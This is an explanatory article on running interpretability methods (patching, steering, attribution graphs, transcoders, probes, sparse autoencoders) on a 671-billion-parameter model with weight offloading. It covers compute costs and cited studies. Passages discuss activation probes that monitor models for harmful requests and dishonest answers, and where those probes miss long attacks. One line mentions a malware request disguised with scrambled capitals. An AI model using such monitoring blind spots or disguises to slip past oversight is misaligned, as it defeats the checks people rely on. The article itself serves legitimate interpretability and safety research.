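Patching everything wastes computation on places that don't matter, so researchers with small models often search instead. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) cites an automated search by Conmy and colleagues that removes connections from the model one at a time and restores any whose removal changes the output too much. Each test keeps the earlier removals that weren't restored, so the program can't set up a test until it has the previous result. Because these passes are dependent, a search with 1,000 tests takes 12.5 days of loading.

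With offloading, a search that needs fewer runs can take longer. Suppose a researcher wants to find the layer after which patching the city's token no longer changes the answer. Bisection, which tests the middle layer and then the middle of the remaining half, finds it in six runs instead of 61, which is about a tenth of the work when the model fits in GPU memory. When the model is offloaded, the exhaustive search is faster because all 61 runs can share one pass through the weights, while bisection needs a new pass for each of its six runs, since each depends on the result of the last.

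Some searches need fewer passes if the program runs the possible next tests in advance. If every test has two outcomes and a fixed rule uses the outcome to choose the next test, ten steps can lead to at most 1,023 different tests. The program can run them all in one batch, then use the results to trace the path the search would have taken. A search of 1,000 steps then takes 100 passes, or 30 hours. This doesn't work when a person chooses each test after looking at the previous result.

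Saved activations also help, because a test that changes something after layer 50 can start from that layer's stored output and load only the last eleven layers, which takes about three minutes. An experimenter who has narrowed a question to the upper part of the model can therefore work interactively, though slowly.

Steering during text generation is harder to speed up. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, steer models of up to 70 billion parameters, spread over four GPUs, by adding a vector to the activations at a chosen layer:

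*h′* = *h* + *αv*

Here *h* is the original activation, *v* is a direction associated with some behavior, and *α* is the strength. The addition requires no extra forward pass, but generating a steered answer of 50 tokens with DeepSeek-V3 takes 50 passes, each depending on the one before, or 15 hours in total. The same passes can generate answers at ten different strengths.

Desai and colleagues measured the effect of steering without generating text. They used multiple-choice questions about behaviors such as power-seeking, where the answer is a single token, A or B, and checked how the model's preference shifted as they raised *α*. With offloading, one pass through the layers could cover any number of questions and strengths. The program can also compute the steering vector in the same pass, since it is the normalized difference between two activations at the layer where the steering happens,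 and add it before moving to the next layer.

### Replacing part of the model with features

Patching shows that an activation matters but not what it represents. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore describe a model's computation in terms of features, which they get by training a second network called a transcoder.

After attention, each layer of a language model has a block called the MLP, which processes each token separately. In a mixture of experts, the experts do the MLP's job. A transcoder learns to imitate the MLP. Given the MLP's input *x*, it computes

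*a* = *f*(*W*enc *x* + *b*enc)

*ŷ* = *W*dec *a* + *b*dec

where *ŷ* is its estimate of the MLP's output and the *W*s and *b*s are learned. The encoder, *W*enc, turns the input into a list *a* that is much longer than *x*, often 32 times as long or more. The function *f* sets negative entries to zero, and the training pushes the transcoder to use few of the rest. Each entry is a feature, and a nonzero feature is active. The decoder, *W*dec, turns the active features back into an MLP output. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages of text that activate it most, and many turn out to correspond to a recognizable concept, such as Texas.

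Ameisen and colleagues mainly used cross-layer transcoders, in which one feature contributes to the MLP outputs of its own layer and every later layer. This shortens the explanations. For an analogy about Zagreb, Croatia and Copenhagen, ordinary per-layer transcoders gave a seven-step chain in which Copenhagen features only activated more Copenhagen features. Cross-layer transcoders reduced this chain to features in layer 1. The shorter explanation is easier to read but may be less faithful, since the original model may actually repeat the step in each layer.

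Replacing all of a model's MLPs with transcoder features gives a rough copy of the model. The best copy of an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the copy so that it matches the original exactly on that prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between each transcoder's output and the true output, and add these differences to the copy as "error nodes". Error nodes can't be interpreted, but they show how much of the computation the features have missed.

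### Frozen attention and backward passes

On the same run, they also record the attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from every earlier token, and keep them fixed from then on. They do the same with the scaling factors that keep the model's activations in a normal range. Only multiplication and addition then remain between one feature and the next, so each feature contributes its activation times a fixed weight to the target feature. These contributions add up exactly to the target's input, before the function *f* is applied. If "Texas" has an activation of 4 and its weight to "say Austin" is 0.5, it contributes 2.

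An attribution graph has a node for each active feature, input token, error and likely output token, and an edge for each contribution one node makes to another. One backward pass computes all the edges into a target node. It works back from the target through the layers, calculating how much the target's input would change if each earlier activation changed. Multiplying these sensitivities by what each earlier feature adds to the residual stream gives the contributions. The calculation treats the MLP outputs as fixed, because the transcoder features already account for them, so it only goes through attention and the residual stream.

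The graph needs one backward pass per target. Haiku's largest transcoder averaged 235 active features per token, or 4,700 for a 20-token prompt. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source library that builds these graphs. According to its page on the Python Package Index (PyPI), it considers up to 7,500 features by default and runs 256 backward passes at a time, so 7,500 features take about 30 batches.

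Those batches may depend on each other if the prompt is long. If a short prompt has fewer active features than the limit, the forward pass determines all the targets, and one trip down the layers can handle them together. When a longer prompt has too many features to process them all, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes start from the output tokens, find the features that influence them most, compute the edges into those features, and repeat. Each round then needs the results of the previous one.

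If a program reloaded all of DeepSeek-V3's weights for each batch, one forward pass and 30 backward passes would take about nine hours. But the backward passes never go through the MLPs, so they don't need the experts, which hold nearly all the weights. The attention weights make up about 11 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters, going by the dimensions in its published configuration. In bf16 they take up 23 GB, which fits on a 32 GB card. A program could keep the attention weights on the card as they load during one forward pass, then run every backward pass without loading anything from disk, including the rounds that depend on earlier results.

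The finished graph is too big to read, often with millions of edges, so the last step is pruning. The program takes the absolute value of each edge and scales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. In the resulting table *A*, the strength of a path is the product of its edges. If "Dallas" supplies 0.5 of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies 0.4 of the input to "say Austin", the path has a strength of 0.2. The total influence of every node on every other, over paths of all lengths, is

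*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

where *I* is the identity matrix. The default settings keep the nodes that account for 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for 98% of what remains. Ameisen and colleagues report about ten times fewer nodes and 500 times fewer edges. Their results for one acronym prompt show what a stricter threshold costs. The completeness score estimates how much of the important input in the graph comes from features rather than from errors or pruned nodes.

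| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning works on the saved table of edges and doesn't need the model, so a researcher can try several thresholds without any more passes.

### What gradients add to memory

Ordinary gradient calculations make offloading awkward. PyTorch needs a layer's weights to work out how the layer's output depends on its input, so it keeps them until the backward pass has used them to compute gradients. With a streamed model, this would stop the GPU from clearing any layer, and the whole model would end up in its memory.

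The usual solution is to run the forward pass without recording anything for gradients, and save only each layer's input. For a 20-token prompt in DeepSeek-V3, those inputs take up less than 20 MB. The program then goes through the layers in reverse order. It reloads each layer, reruns it from its saved input with recording on, passes the gradient to the layer before it, and clears the layer from memory. The two passes take 37 minutes of loading in total, and the program never holds more than one layer in memory.

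Attribution patching uses gradients of this kind to estimate the effect of every patch at once. Each estimate is the difference between the two activations multiplied by the gradient of the output with respect to the activation being patched. On a model held in GPU memory, this replaces 1,220 runs with two forward runs and one backward run. Hanna and colleagues describe such estimates as faster but less accurate, but for a map of this size offloading makes them slower too, because they need two passes through the weights and the real patches need only one. The estimates become worthwhile when there are so many patches, for instance one for every feature, that the arithmetic takes longer than loading the weights.

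Attribution graphs have a different memory problem, because the frozen attention patterns contain a number for each pair of tokens in each head. In DeepSeek-V3, these patterns take about 6 MB in bf16 for a 20-token prompt and 35 GB for a 1,500-token prompt. The table of edges grows in the same way, since longer prompts have more active features, and Hanna and colleagues warn that it can become prohibitively large. Attribution graphs are therefore mostly a tool for short prompts, even with offloading.

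The table compares the designs for DeepSeek-V3. The rows for graphs assume that someone has trained transcoders for it.

| Study of one 20-token prompt or pair | Passes over all the weights | Time spent loading the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,220 patched runs, one at a time | 1,220 | about 15 days |
| 1,220 patched runs in one batch | 1 | 18 minutes |
| Gradient estimates of the same patches | 2 | 37 minutes |
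| 1,000 tests, each chosen from the last result | 1,000 | 12.5 days |
| Attribution graph, reloading everything for each batch | 31 | about 9 hours |
| Attribution graph, attention weights kept on the GPU | 1 | 18 minutes |
| One steered answer of 50 tokens | 50 | 15 hours |

### What circuit-tracer keeps off the GPU

No current tool seems to offer the fast version of the graph for a very large model. Hanna and colleagues tested circuit-tracer on models of up to 14 billion parameters, and the library is designed for a model held on a single GPU. It uses offloading mainly for the transcoders, which are often much larger than the model they describe. By default it leaves their decoders on disk and reads them only when needed, so memory use is close to that of the model alone.

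The command-line version also has an "offload" option for CPU or disk. PyPI lists it as a memory optimization without specifying which weights it moves. The library can run on either TransformerLens, the default, or NNsight. It is faster and uses less memory with TransformerLens. NNsight supports most models on Hugging Face, but Hanna and colleagues note that it is experimental and can't offload the model while computing a graph. Offloading support is therefore weakest for newer and less common architectures.

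A researcher could write the graph calculation as a layer-by-layer program, but it would be useless without transcoders. The package page's list from May 2026 includes cross-layer transcoders for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, a mixture of experts, so that architecture isn't an obstacle in itself. The largest model on the list is Google's Gemma 3 27B, with per-layer transcoders. It has about a twenty-fifth as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3 and fits on one 80 GB GPU in bf16.

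Transcoders for a giant model would be very large. One set for Gemma 3 27B has 262,000 features per layer. With 62 layers and 5,376 activations per token in each, its encoders and decoders have about 175 billion parameters, more than six times as many as the model. A set for DeepSeek-V3 with 32 features per activation would have about 200 billion, or 400 GB at two bytes each. Storage isn't the main difficulty, since a graph uses the decoder entries of only a few thousand active features. But the forward pass needs all the encoders, which are half of the total and would add about six minutes of loading at lmprobe's rate.

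Training transcoders takes much more compute than using them. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on one H100 takes 210 hours for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 3,844 hours for the 9-billion version. The larger run takes 18 times as long for a model 4.5 times the size, partly because it has more features and more training text. They do not extrapolate to models with hundreds of billions of parameters, where collecting the training activations is itself a large job. They also suggest making graphs from the model's raw neurons, which requires no training, but both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than neurons on their measures.

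For now, a researcher with one GPU can do activation patching on a 671-billion-parameter model in an afternoon, but can't make an attribution graph without first training transcoders for the model.

### What one prompt can establish

Single-prompt studies can tolerate slow passes because they need so few of them. Needing few passes helps only if one prompt is enough to answer the question. A study of one prompt can show that a mechanism operates there, but it gives much less evidence about how the model works in general.

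The Dallas example is strong evidence about how the model answers that one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues found Texas features in the graph, suppressed them in the original model, activated California features instead, and got "Sacramento". Hanna and colleagues repeated this on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with a slightly different sentence. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. Rerunning the same prompt would add nothing, since the model does the same thing every time under fixed conditions. The results show that both models can identify the state as a step toward naming the city, and they rule out the claim that the models only recall a memorized phrase.

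A circuit traced on one prompt is weak evidence about other prompts. If a researcher picks one prompt at random from some class and finds the mechanism, then at the 95% confidence level the mechanism could still be absent from up to 95% of the class. If the researcher finds it in all of twenty random prompts, that limit falls to 14%. Published examples are not picked at random. Lindsey and colleagues call theirs "existence proofs" and say that they are a biased sample of cases where the method worked. By their rough estimate, the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

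Failures are more common for some behaviors than others, which makes the bias worse. A graph with frozen attention can't explain why the model attended to one token rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model picked "B" because of a feature active just after the correct option, but not how it knew that 1945 was right. When they disguised a request for malware with scrambled capital letters, almost every node on the disguised words was an error node. A collection of successful graphs will therefore provide little evidence about behaviors that depend mainly on attention or on unusual text.

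Lindsey and colleagues' results on other prompts show why it matters to study more than one. Haiku appeared to plan the rhyme of a poem's next line before writing it, and suppressing the planned word changed the line's ending. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some of the words. Studying a single poem could have suggested either that the model plans its rhymes or that it doesn't, depending on the poem.

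Features can also be narrower than their labels. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, as a real "say 'during'" feature would be, but found none. Two graphs of the same behavior can therefore contain different features, which makes it hard to count how often a mechanism recurs. Hanna and colleagues consider it an open question how to combine the circuits of many prompts into an account of a whole task.

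A graph of one prompt leaves out inactive features, but sometimes an inactive feature is the explanation. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default and turn off when it recognizes a name. Ameisen and colleagues found this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin". The Jordan graph alone would have omitted the suppressed features.

In a joint review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode call these graphs "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not how it adds numbers in general. To look beyond single prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in *Circuit Tracing* and recorded which features were active on each. The results also corrected some of the feature labels. One feature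 had been labeled as a marker of sums ending in 5, but it responded only to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

The main defense of studying single cases is that researchers test their explanations by intervening on the original model. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust the explanation to fit the result. Across many pairs of features, influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much removing the earlier feature changed the later one. This is good support, but the design of the experiment sometimes guarantees the effects on features close to the intervention, so the change in the model's final answer is more convincing evidence. Ameisen and colleagues also tried the intervention at several layers and usually reported the one with the largest effect. Even a careful intervention tests the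 mechanism only on the prompt where the researcher performs it.

Researchers who use offloading can still trace more than one prompt. If the rate of one informative graph in four held for another model, a single prompt would have a 25% chance of producing an informative graph, and eight independent prompts would have a 90% chance of producing at least one. All eight forward runs fit in the same pass. The rate may well be lower with a giant model, since Haiku's transcoder had 30 million features and Anthropic trained it on about 16 billion tokens.

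A researcher can get a sample with less work by finding the mechanism on one prompt and then testing it on many. After tracing the Dallas prompt, they could write 200 sentences about other cities, replace the state in each by patching, and count how often the capital changes to match. This takes one more pass through the model. If the capital changed to match in 150 of the sentences, the rate would be 75%, give or take 6 points, for sentences of that type. Reading 200 attribution graphs would take far longer. Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes that someone has to label and group by hand, so human time limits the number of graphs more than disk speed does.

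### Sending the experiment to a loaded model

A researcher whose experiments depend on each other can avoid the 18-minute wait by using a model already loaded in GPU memory elsewhere. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues run one such shared service, NDIF. The researcher writes the experiment with the NNsight library, which turns it into a list of operations and sends it to a cluster. The cluster applies the patches during the model's forward pass and returns only the results the researcher asked to save, which are typically much smaller than the activations. Petals, an older system that spreads a model over volunteers' computers, has to send activations to the researcher's machine and back for each patch. It was about as fast as NDIF at ordinary inference but much slower at patching.

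Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with running the same patching experiment on their own cluster node, for models of up to 66 billion parameters. Communication added a roughly constant delay regardless of model size, so NDIF was faster from about 3 billion parameters upward. They didn't compare it with offloading, but a service that already holds a giant model would remove the six hours of loading otherwise needed for twenty hand-picked rounds of patching.

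For a batch of patches planned in advance, the advantage shrinks to those first 18 minutes. Offloading also works for models that NDIF doesn't host, such as one the researcher has fine-tuned. The NDIF code is free to install elsewhere, but only on a cluster big enough for the model. Hanna and colleagues planned to connect circuit-tracer to NDIF so that people could build attribution graphs on its hardware, but had not finished when they published their paper in November 2025.

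## Reading activations from a 671-billion-parameter model on one GPU

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to test what information they carry. To find out whether DeepSeek-V3 internally distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, for example, a researcher runs a few hundred labelled prompts of each kind through the model, saves the activations at some layer, and trains the classifier to tell the two groups apart. Because all the prompts exist before the run starts, the layer-by-layer schedule can process them in one pass over the weights.

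The developer of the lmprobe library built it mainly to help people detect misuse of chatbots. One of its backends reads weights from disk for models that exceed CPU memory, and DeepSeek-V3 is the largest model the developer has tested with it. The speed and memory figures for that model come from the developer, and there seem to be no independent measurements.

### What happens to each layer

The program first reads one layer from the published weight files and converts its weights from FP8, an 8-bit format, to bf16. An FP8 weight has only three bits for its fraction, so the files also contain scale factors, each shared by a block of weights. The program multiplies each weight by its block's factor and rounds the product to bf16, which changes it by at most 0.4%. It then packs the separate expert matrices into larger arrays, because the model's code requires all of a layer's experts together.

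Once the layer is on the GPU, the program runs every batch of prompts through it, saves the data the researcher requested, and clears the layer from memory. Besides activations, this data can include scores from the router, the part of an MoE layer that picks the experts. Researchers can use the router's 256 scores per token to check whether certain kinds of text go to certain experts.

According to the lmprobe documentation, a card with 24 to 32 GB is enough. On a 24 GB card, a 22 GB layer leaves about 2 GB for everything else. For a batch of 16 prompts of 256 tokens, the activations entering a layer take up 59 MB, so short prompts fit easily, but long ones may need smaller batches.

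### When arithmetic overtakes loading

According to the lmprobe documentation, 20,000 prompts take roughly as long as 100. This is optimistic, and counting the operations in a layer shows how far it is true.

According to DeepSeek-V3's published configuration, each token in an MoE layer uses eight of the 256 experts plus one expert shared by all tokens. Each expert has three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 weights, so the nine experts have 396 million weights in total. Attention adds 187 million. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition, which makes about 1.17 billion operations per token per layer.

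The GPU's speed has to be estimated from a run on a different model. In fpwap's longest measured run, an RTX 5090 processed 1,221 tokens per second on a 70-billion-parameter Llama, or about 170 trillion operations per second. At that speed, the GPU would process 2.7 million tokens through one layer of DeepSeek-V3 in the 18 seconds it takes to load that layer. Computation therefore takes longer than loading above about 10,000 prompts of 256 tokens.

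That is probably optimistic for a mixture of experts. In a batch of 4,096 tokens, each expert receives 128 on average, and GPUs are less efficient at many small multiplications than at a few large ones. If the GPU reached only a quarter of the speed, the crossover would come at about 2,600 prompts.

| Prompts of 256 tokens | Total time at 170 trillion operations per second | Total time at a quarter of that speed |
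|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 1,000 | 20 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 5,000 | 27 minutes | 54 minutes |
| 20,000 | 54 minutes | 2 hours 40 minutes |

The claim holds for up to about a thousand prompts. At 20,000 it is wrong by a factor of three to eight, though the time per prompt still falls from 11 seconds to half a second or less. A program could save some time by reading the next layer into CPU memory while the GPU works on the current one. At the faster speed, that would cut the time for 20,000 prompts to about 36 minutes.

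### fpwap's targets and measurements

Accelerate reloads the weights for every batch, which fpwap's developer says moves hundreds of terabytes for 10,000 prompts on a 70-billion-parameter model. That figure holds for batches of about seven prompts or fewer. In batches of 16, the prompts take 625 passes over 141 GB of weights, or 88 TB. The layer-by-layer schedule moves the 141 GB once.

The project's page has one table of speeds from actual runs and another of goals, which the developer labels "Targets, not measurements". The goals for processing 10,000 prompts of 256 tokens are 45 minutes on Llama 3.1 70B and four hours on Llama 3.1 405B, or at least 950 and 180 tokens per second, respectively.

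The 70B run beat its target, although with prompts half as long. The 405B run reached only 45.7 tokens per second, a quarter of the target, but it used only 256 prompts. It took twelve minutes, and at the 70B run's arithmetic speed the computation would take under three, so most of the time probably went into moving weights. This is hard to reconcile with the developer's report that the GPU never waited for a layer to load. With 10,000 prompts, the same arithmetic speed would give a little over 200 tokens per second, so the four-hour target is plausible, but no published run has tested it.

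fpwap's developer also checked the activations themselves. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama in bf16, they matched those of an ordinary run bit for bit at every layer, as long as both runs used the same batch size.

### Cheaper prefill on a faster link

Reading activations from fixed text is the same computation as prefill, so improvements to offloaded prefill apply to it directly. Dborin's *FlashOffload* describes one such improvement from the inference company Doubleword. Doubleword used a GH200, a machine whose CPU and GPU share a link of up to 450 GB/s, about ten times the rate measured for a PCIe 5.0 link. It ran DeepSeek V4 Flash in 4-bit form, which needs about 160 GB and has to be split between 96 GB of GPU memory and 120 GB of CPU memory.

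SGLang normally stops the GPU while it copies offloaded weights, as Accelerate does. Doubleword's version reserves GPU memory for two layers' experts and loads one layer's experts while the GPU computes with the other's. This cut the time for a 16,384-token prefill from 2.1 seconds to 1.47.

The post's main claim is that prefill becomes seven times cheaper. This is the company's own result, and it depends on an unusual comparison between the cost of a fully busy machine, rented at a spot price of $1 an hour, and the price DeepSeek charges its API customers. By the same calculation, SGLang's ordinary offloading was already about five times cheaper. Dborin gives no figure for hardware that holds the whole model in GPU memory, so the test doesn't show that offloading is cheaper than buying enough GPUs.

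For research, it is more useful to know how a faster link changes the schedule. The table shows how many tokens the GPU could process, at 170 trillion operations per second, while one 22 GB layer of DeepSeek-V3 is transferred to it.

| Where the layer is stored | Time to reach the GPU | Tokens processed in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Disk, at lmprobe's rate | 18 seconds | 2.7 million |
| CPU memory, PCIe 5.0 link | 0.5 seconds | 75,000 |
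| CPU memory, GH200 link | 0.05 seconds | 7,000 |

When weights load from disk, the GPU needs a whole dataset's tokens to stay busy while the next layer loads. On a GH200, a single batch is enough, so the program can reload the weights for every batch with little slowdown and never has to store a whole dataset's activations between layers. The last row is only an illustration, because all of DeepSeek-V3 would not fit in the memory of the machine Doubleword used.

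### Room for the activations

With weights on disk, the intermediate results need a lot of space. DeepSeek-V3 produces 7,168 activations per token at each layer, which take up 14,336 bytes in bf16. For 20,000 prompts of 256 tokens, that comes to 73 GB per layer.

The program needs only one such copy at a time, because each layer's results can replace the previous layer's. fpwap can't yet put it on disk, and the lmprobe documentation doesn't specify where that library stores it. CPU memory is a better place for it than disk, because a 5 GB/s SSD would take about 29 seconds per layer to read the old copy and write the new one, which is longer than it takes to load the weights. If the copy doesn't fit in CPU memory, the researcher can split the dataset in two and run a second pass, which adds 18 minutes of loading.

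Long prompts fill this space quickly. A machine with 100 GB free can hold the activations of 27,000 prompts of 256 tokens each, but only about 70 prompts of 100,000 tokens each.

The activations the researcher wants to keep are stored separately. Saving them for every token at all 61 layers would take 4.5 TB, but saving only three layers takes 220 GB, which fits on an ordinary SSD.

### What mean pooling discards

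To save space, lmprobe can average each prompt's activations over its tokens as it captures them (mean pooling). Each prompt then has one list of 7,168 numbers per layer instead of 256 lists. The averaged activations for 20,000 prompts take up 287 MB per layer, or 17.5 GB for the whole model.

Averaging activations over a prompt's tokens loses which token carried a piece of information and the order in which things appeared. It also dilutes anything present on only a few tokens. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, so its score for an averaged prompt is the average of its scores for the individual tokens. If one token in a 256-token prompt scores +50 and the other 255 score −1 each, the average is −0.8, and the probe classifies the prompt as negative.

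Google DeepMind ran into this problem when it built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of probe on 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short single requests. They tested the probes on short attacks and on attacks inside very long prompts full of code. The harmless long prompts in the test averaged over 900,000 tokens.

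| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention (learned weighting of tokens) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, highest-scoring 10-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Kramár and colleagues attribute their linear probe's general weakness to training settings they had tuned for larger probes. Those settings can't explain why the probe did so much worse on long prompts than on short ones. The lack of long training examples matters too, since an attention probe that also trained on long prompts missed only 1.3% of the long attacks. Averaging dilutes a signal far less over 256 tokens than over 900,000, and it works well for properties of a whole text, such as its language or topic.

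According to lmprobe's *HuggingFace Activation Datasets*, a researcher who saved only pooled activations has to extract them again to try another kind of pooling. With DeepSeek-V3 that means another full run, so it makes sense to save the average and the last token's activations together. If the researcher already knows which layer to study, it is better to save every token's activations at that layer, which takes 73 GB. The pooled files are small enough to publish, so other people can train probes on them without running the model.

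### How many examples a probe needs

A linear probe on DeepSeek-V3 has 7,168 weights, usually many more than the number of training examples, so some setting of the weights will almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Accuracy on the training prompts is therefore meaningless, and the researcher has to test on new ones. lmprobe includes a check with shuffled labels. It also includes classifiers that use only the text or its length, to help show whether the probe learned more than surface features.

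The number of training examples a probe needs depends on the concept. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on activations from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instruction. The study used 10 to 590 conversations written by other language models to train the probes, and tested them on separate datasets. The scores below are AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance. They are for training data written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which gave the largest gain on instruction following.

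| Concept | 10 examples | 80 examples | 170 examples | 590 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Harmful reply | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Reply follows the instruction | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

A probe for instruction following needs more data because the concept takes many unrelated forms. Ignoring a supplied document and refusing a harmless request are both failures to follow instructions, but training a probe on examples of one doesn't help it much with the other. Within a single kind of conversation, all three concepts needed similar amounts of data, and 7 to 17 examples gave half of the total improvement.

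Checkervarty turns this into a rule for planning. The researcher lists the *K* kinds of conversation the concept covers, trains a probe on each kind, and measures its average AUROC, *T*, on the others. The number of examples needed for one kind is then multiplied by roughly

*R* = 1 + 2(*K* − 1)(1 − *T*)

*R* is 1 when probes transfer perfectly (*T* = 1) and equals *K* when they transfer no better than chance (*T* = 0.5). For instruction following, with six kinds and a *T* of 0.80, the formula gives 3, but the measured value is about 5. The formula is a rough guide based on only three concepts and one type of probe.

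Positive examples can be scarce, for instance when a model rarely misbehaves. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained spam detectors on one to ten spam emails. Using 1,750 ordinary emails, instead of only as many as the spam emails, raised the AUROC of their five best probes by 0.045 on average. In a similar test for dishonest answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama, using 340 honest answers raised it by 0.055. The benefit mostly disappeared with 50 or more positive examples, and it didn't clearly carry over to spam text messages. Larger models tended to need fewer positive examples, but the trend was uneven, and the models compared were far smaller than DeepSeek-V3.

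Offloading barely restricts any of these designs. On DeepSeek-V3, 600 prompts of 256 tokens take between 19 and 23 minutes, and using only 80 prompts would save at most four minutes. The 1,750 extra negatives would add 3 to 12 minutes. Even the Google DeepMind training set would fit in one run if the prompts were short.

More of the prompts should go to the test set than to the training set. An AUROC of 0.90 measured on 100 positive and 100 negative prompts has a standard error of about 0.02, which is too large to distinguish many competing probes. With 1,000 of each, the standard error falls to 0.007. A large test set also protects against the common mistake of choosing a layer on the same prompts used to report the result. One pass yields activations from all 61 layers, and the best of 61 probes chosen this way will look better than it is. A researcher who has already settled on a middle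 layer can end the run there. For example, stopping after layer 30 halves the loading time to about nine minutes.

### Answers the model has to write first

To study activations on the model's own long answers, researchers must first generate those answers. At one pass per token, generating 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would take about 12.5 days of loading weights. Reading the activations from the finished answers takes 25 to 45 minutes. Later sections cover faster ways to generate text.

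Text from other models avoids the wait, and it worked well for two of Checkervarty's three concepts. It is riskier for studying what the model itself intends. Checkervarty cites a 2026 study by Kirch and colleagues, which found that the method of generating training data matters most for behaviors defined by a response's intent rather than its wording.

A hosted copy of the same model is often a better source of answers. The researcher buys the answers through an API, then runs the full conversations through the offloaded copy and saves the activations. Apart from rounding, these match the hosted model's activations when it generated the answers, provided the host serves the same weights and the researcher reproduces the exact prompt. If the host adds hidden instructions to the conversation, the offloaded copy's input will differ from the hosted model's.

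## Collecting three billion tokens of activations for a sparse autoencoder

Unlike a probe, which tests for a concept the researcher has already chosen, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds concepts in a model's activations without a list of what to look for. Training an SAE takes millions or billions of tokens, while a probe needs a few thousand short prompts. The computation on the model is the same, so one GPU can still use the layer-by-layer schedule, but at this scale loading the weights takes a small part of the time.

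### What an SAE learns from

An SAE has the same structure as the transcoders behind attribution graphs, except that it learns to reproduce its own input. From a token's activations *x* at one layer, it computes an estimate *x̂*. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs for Alibaba's smaller Qwen3 models to minimize

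loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* × (number of active features)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds *λ* for each active feature, so using a feature lowers the loss only if it reduces the error by more than *λ*.

Each token supplies one training example, and the SAE can only learn features that appear in its examples. If a feature is active on a fraction *p* of tokens, the probability that it never appears in a sample of *U* independent tokens is (1 − *p*)^*U* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026, *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*). A feature active on one token in ten million has a 61% chance of not appearing in 5 million tokens and a 0.7% chance of not appearing in 50 million. In 3 billion tokens, it should appear about 300 times. Real tokens come in documents and are correlated, so the true chance of missing a feature is higher.

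Larger models probably need more data because they represent more concepts and draw finer distinctions between them, according to the interpretability company Goodfire. It estimates that smaller models need tens of millions of tokens and the largest need billions. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, which used 4 billion tokens for SAEs with 16,400 features and 16 billion for SAEs with a million. The developers chose these amounts, which may be well above the minimum needed.

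### Goodfire's overnight run

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, a post from February 2026, describes collecting activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter MoE model. For a first analysis, the company saved one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens, roughly half the length of English Wikipedia. They took up about 33 TB after compression. Goodfire estimates that the job would take over a year at 100 tokens per second, though the exact figure is slightly less, at 347 days.

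Goodfire instead modified SGLang, the inference server, and spread the model over nodes of eight GPUs. The text already existed, so the server only had to do prefill. The difficult part was moving the activations off the GPUs without stalling them. The program copies each batch of activations to a spare buffer in GPU memory, a separate thread moves it to pinned CPU memory, and another thread compresses it and writes it to disk. The last thread also matches activations to documents, because SGLang merges short texts into one batch and splits long ones.

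Each node processed 14,000 tokens per second, and ten nodes finished the job in six hours. Goodfire says a more naive approach on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week.

### The same run on one GPU

Six hours on 80 GPUs is 480 GPU-hours, or 20 days on one GPU. Offloading doesn't change the amount of arithmetic, so a single GPU of the same speed would need at least about 20 days.

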